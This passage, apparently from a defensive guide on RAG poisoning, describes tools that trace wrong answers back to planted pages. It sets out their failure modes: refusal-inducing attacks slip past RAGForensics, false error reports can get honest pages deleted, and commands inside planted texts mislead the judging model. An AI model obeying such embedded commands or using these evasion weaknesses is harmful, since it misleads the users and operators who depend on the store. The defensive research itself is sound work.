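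With five planted pages at the top of the results, this takes about ten judgments. The operator then asks the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model itself. In the main tests, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 percent of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of harmless ones.

The second step looks for pages that support the reported answer, without checking whether that answer is true. If someone falsely reported 4,700 as an error, RAGForensics would flag the honest court pages. RAGForensics assumes that users report honestly, but if traced pages were deleted automatically, an attacker could use false reports to remove honest ones, so a person should confirm each deletion.

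RAGForensics also has trouble with attacks that make a system refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, reports that RAGForensics missed 61 to 80 percent of the texts planted by four such attacks on Natural Questions. Even after the flagged texts were removed, the attacks succeeded on 68 to 93 percent of questions. Commands in the planted texts had misled the model that was judging them.

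Their replacement, RAGOrigin, scores each text by its similarity to the question, by how well it helps a small model predict the question, and by how probable it makes the wrong answer, instead of asking a model for a verdict. It then splits the texts into two groups and identifies the higher-scoring group as the cause of the wrong answer. Removing those texts cut the success rate of all nine attacks on Natural Questions to zero. A trace took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. Because the method always forms two groups, it needs a separate test for errors that no planted text caused.

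Both systems search beyond the chunks the generator read, because an attacker may have planted more pages than fit in the top-k. Deleting only the first five would let the next ones move up.

#### Finding the exact words

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the store as it is when the report arrives, so they can miss a page that has changed since the answer was generated. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) instead uses a record of the original run. Its system, RAGCharacter, saves the question, the answer, the full prompt, and the identity and position of every chunk in the prompt, which takes no extra model calls.

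After a wrong answer is reported, RAGCharacter hides parts of the saved prompt and runs the generator again to see whether the answer disappears. It first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains it, which often settles the case with one call. Otherwise it tests up to five chunks, then five sentences and 12 shorter phrases, and narrows down the best match. It can repeat this for three rounds, so a hard case may take dozens of calls. Unlike the other two systems, it never checks for planted pages outside the prompt, so an operator would still have to search the store for them.

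Finding the exact planted words matters when they are part of an otherwise legitimate article. Deleting a 1,024-token chunk to remove a 60-token false claim discards text that is 94 percent good. But Cui and Liu warn that if a short piece of the planted text is left behind, it may work again after the system re-chunks the document. Correcting the source document and ingesting it again is safer than editing the chunk.

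#### Removing every copy

The operator can only undo what the system has kept track of.

| Task | What the system must have saved |
|---|---|
| Restore a wrongly removed document | Original file, source, detector version and score |
| Trace an answer through the current store | Question and wrong answer, with the retriever still available |
| Find the exact words responsible | Full prompt, answer, chunk identities and boundaries |
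| Delete all copies of a text | Links from the source document to its chunks, parent sections and summaries |
| Clear cached answers | The source documents behind each answer |
| Keep the page from returning | Its address and a hash of the removed text |

If the source page is still online, the crawler may fetch it again the next day. Blocking the page's hash stops only an identical copy, so the operator may also need to block the address or hold new versions for review.

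Saved prompts also let the operator find everyone who received an answer based on the planted page and send them a correction. With passages as short as those in Natural Questions, a saved prompt takes only a few kilobytes. Privacy is the greater concern, because the log contains users' questions and copies of internal documents. It needs access controls at least as strict as those on the store.
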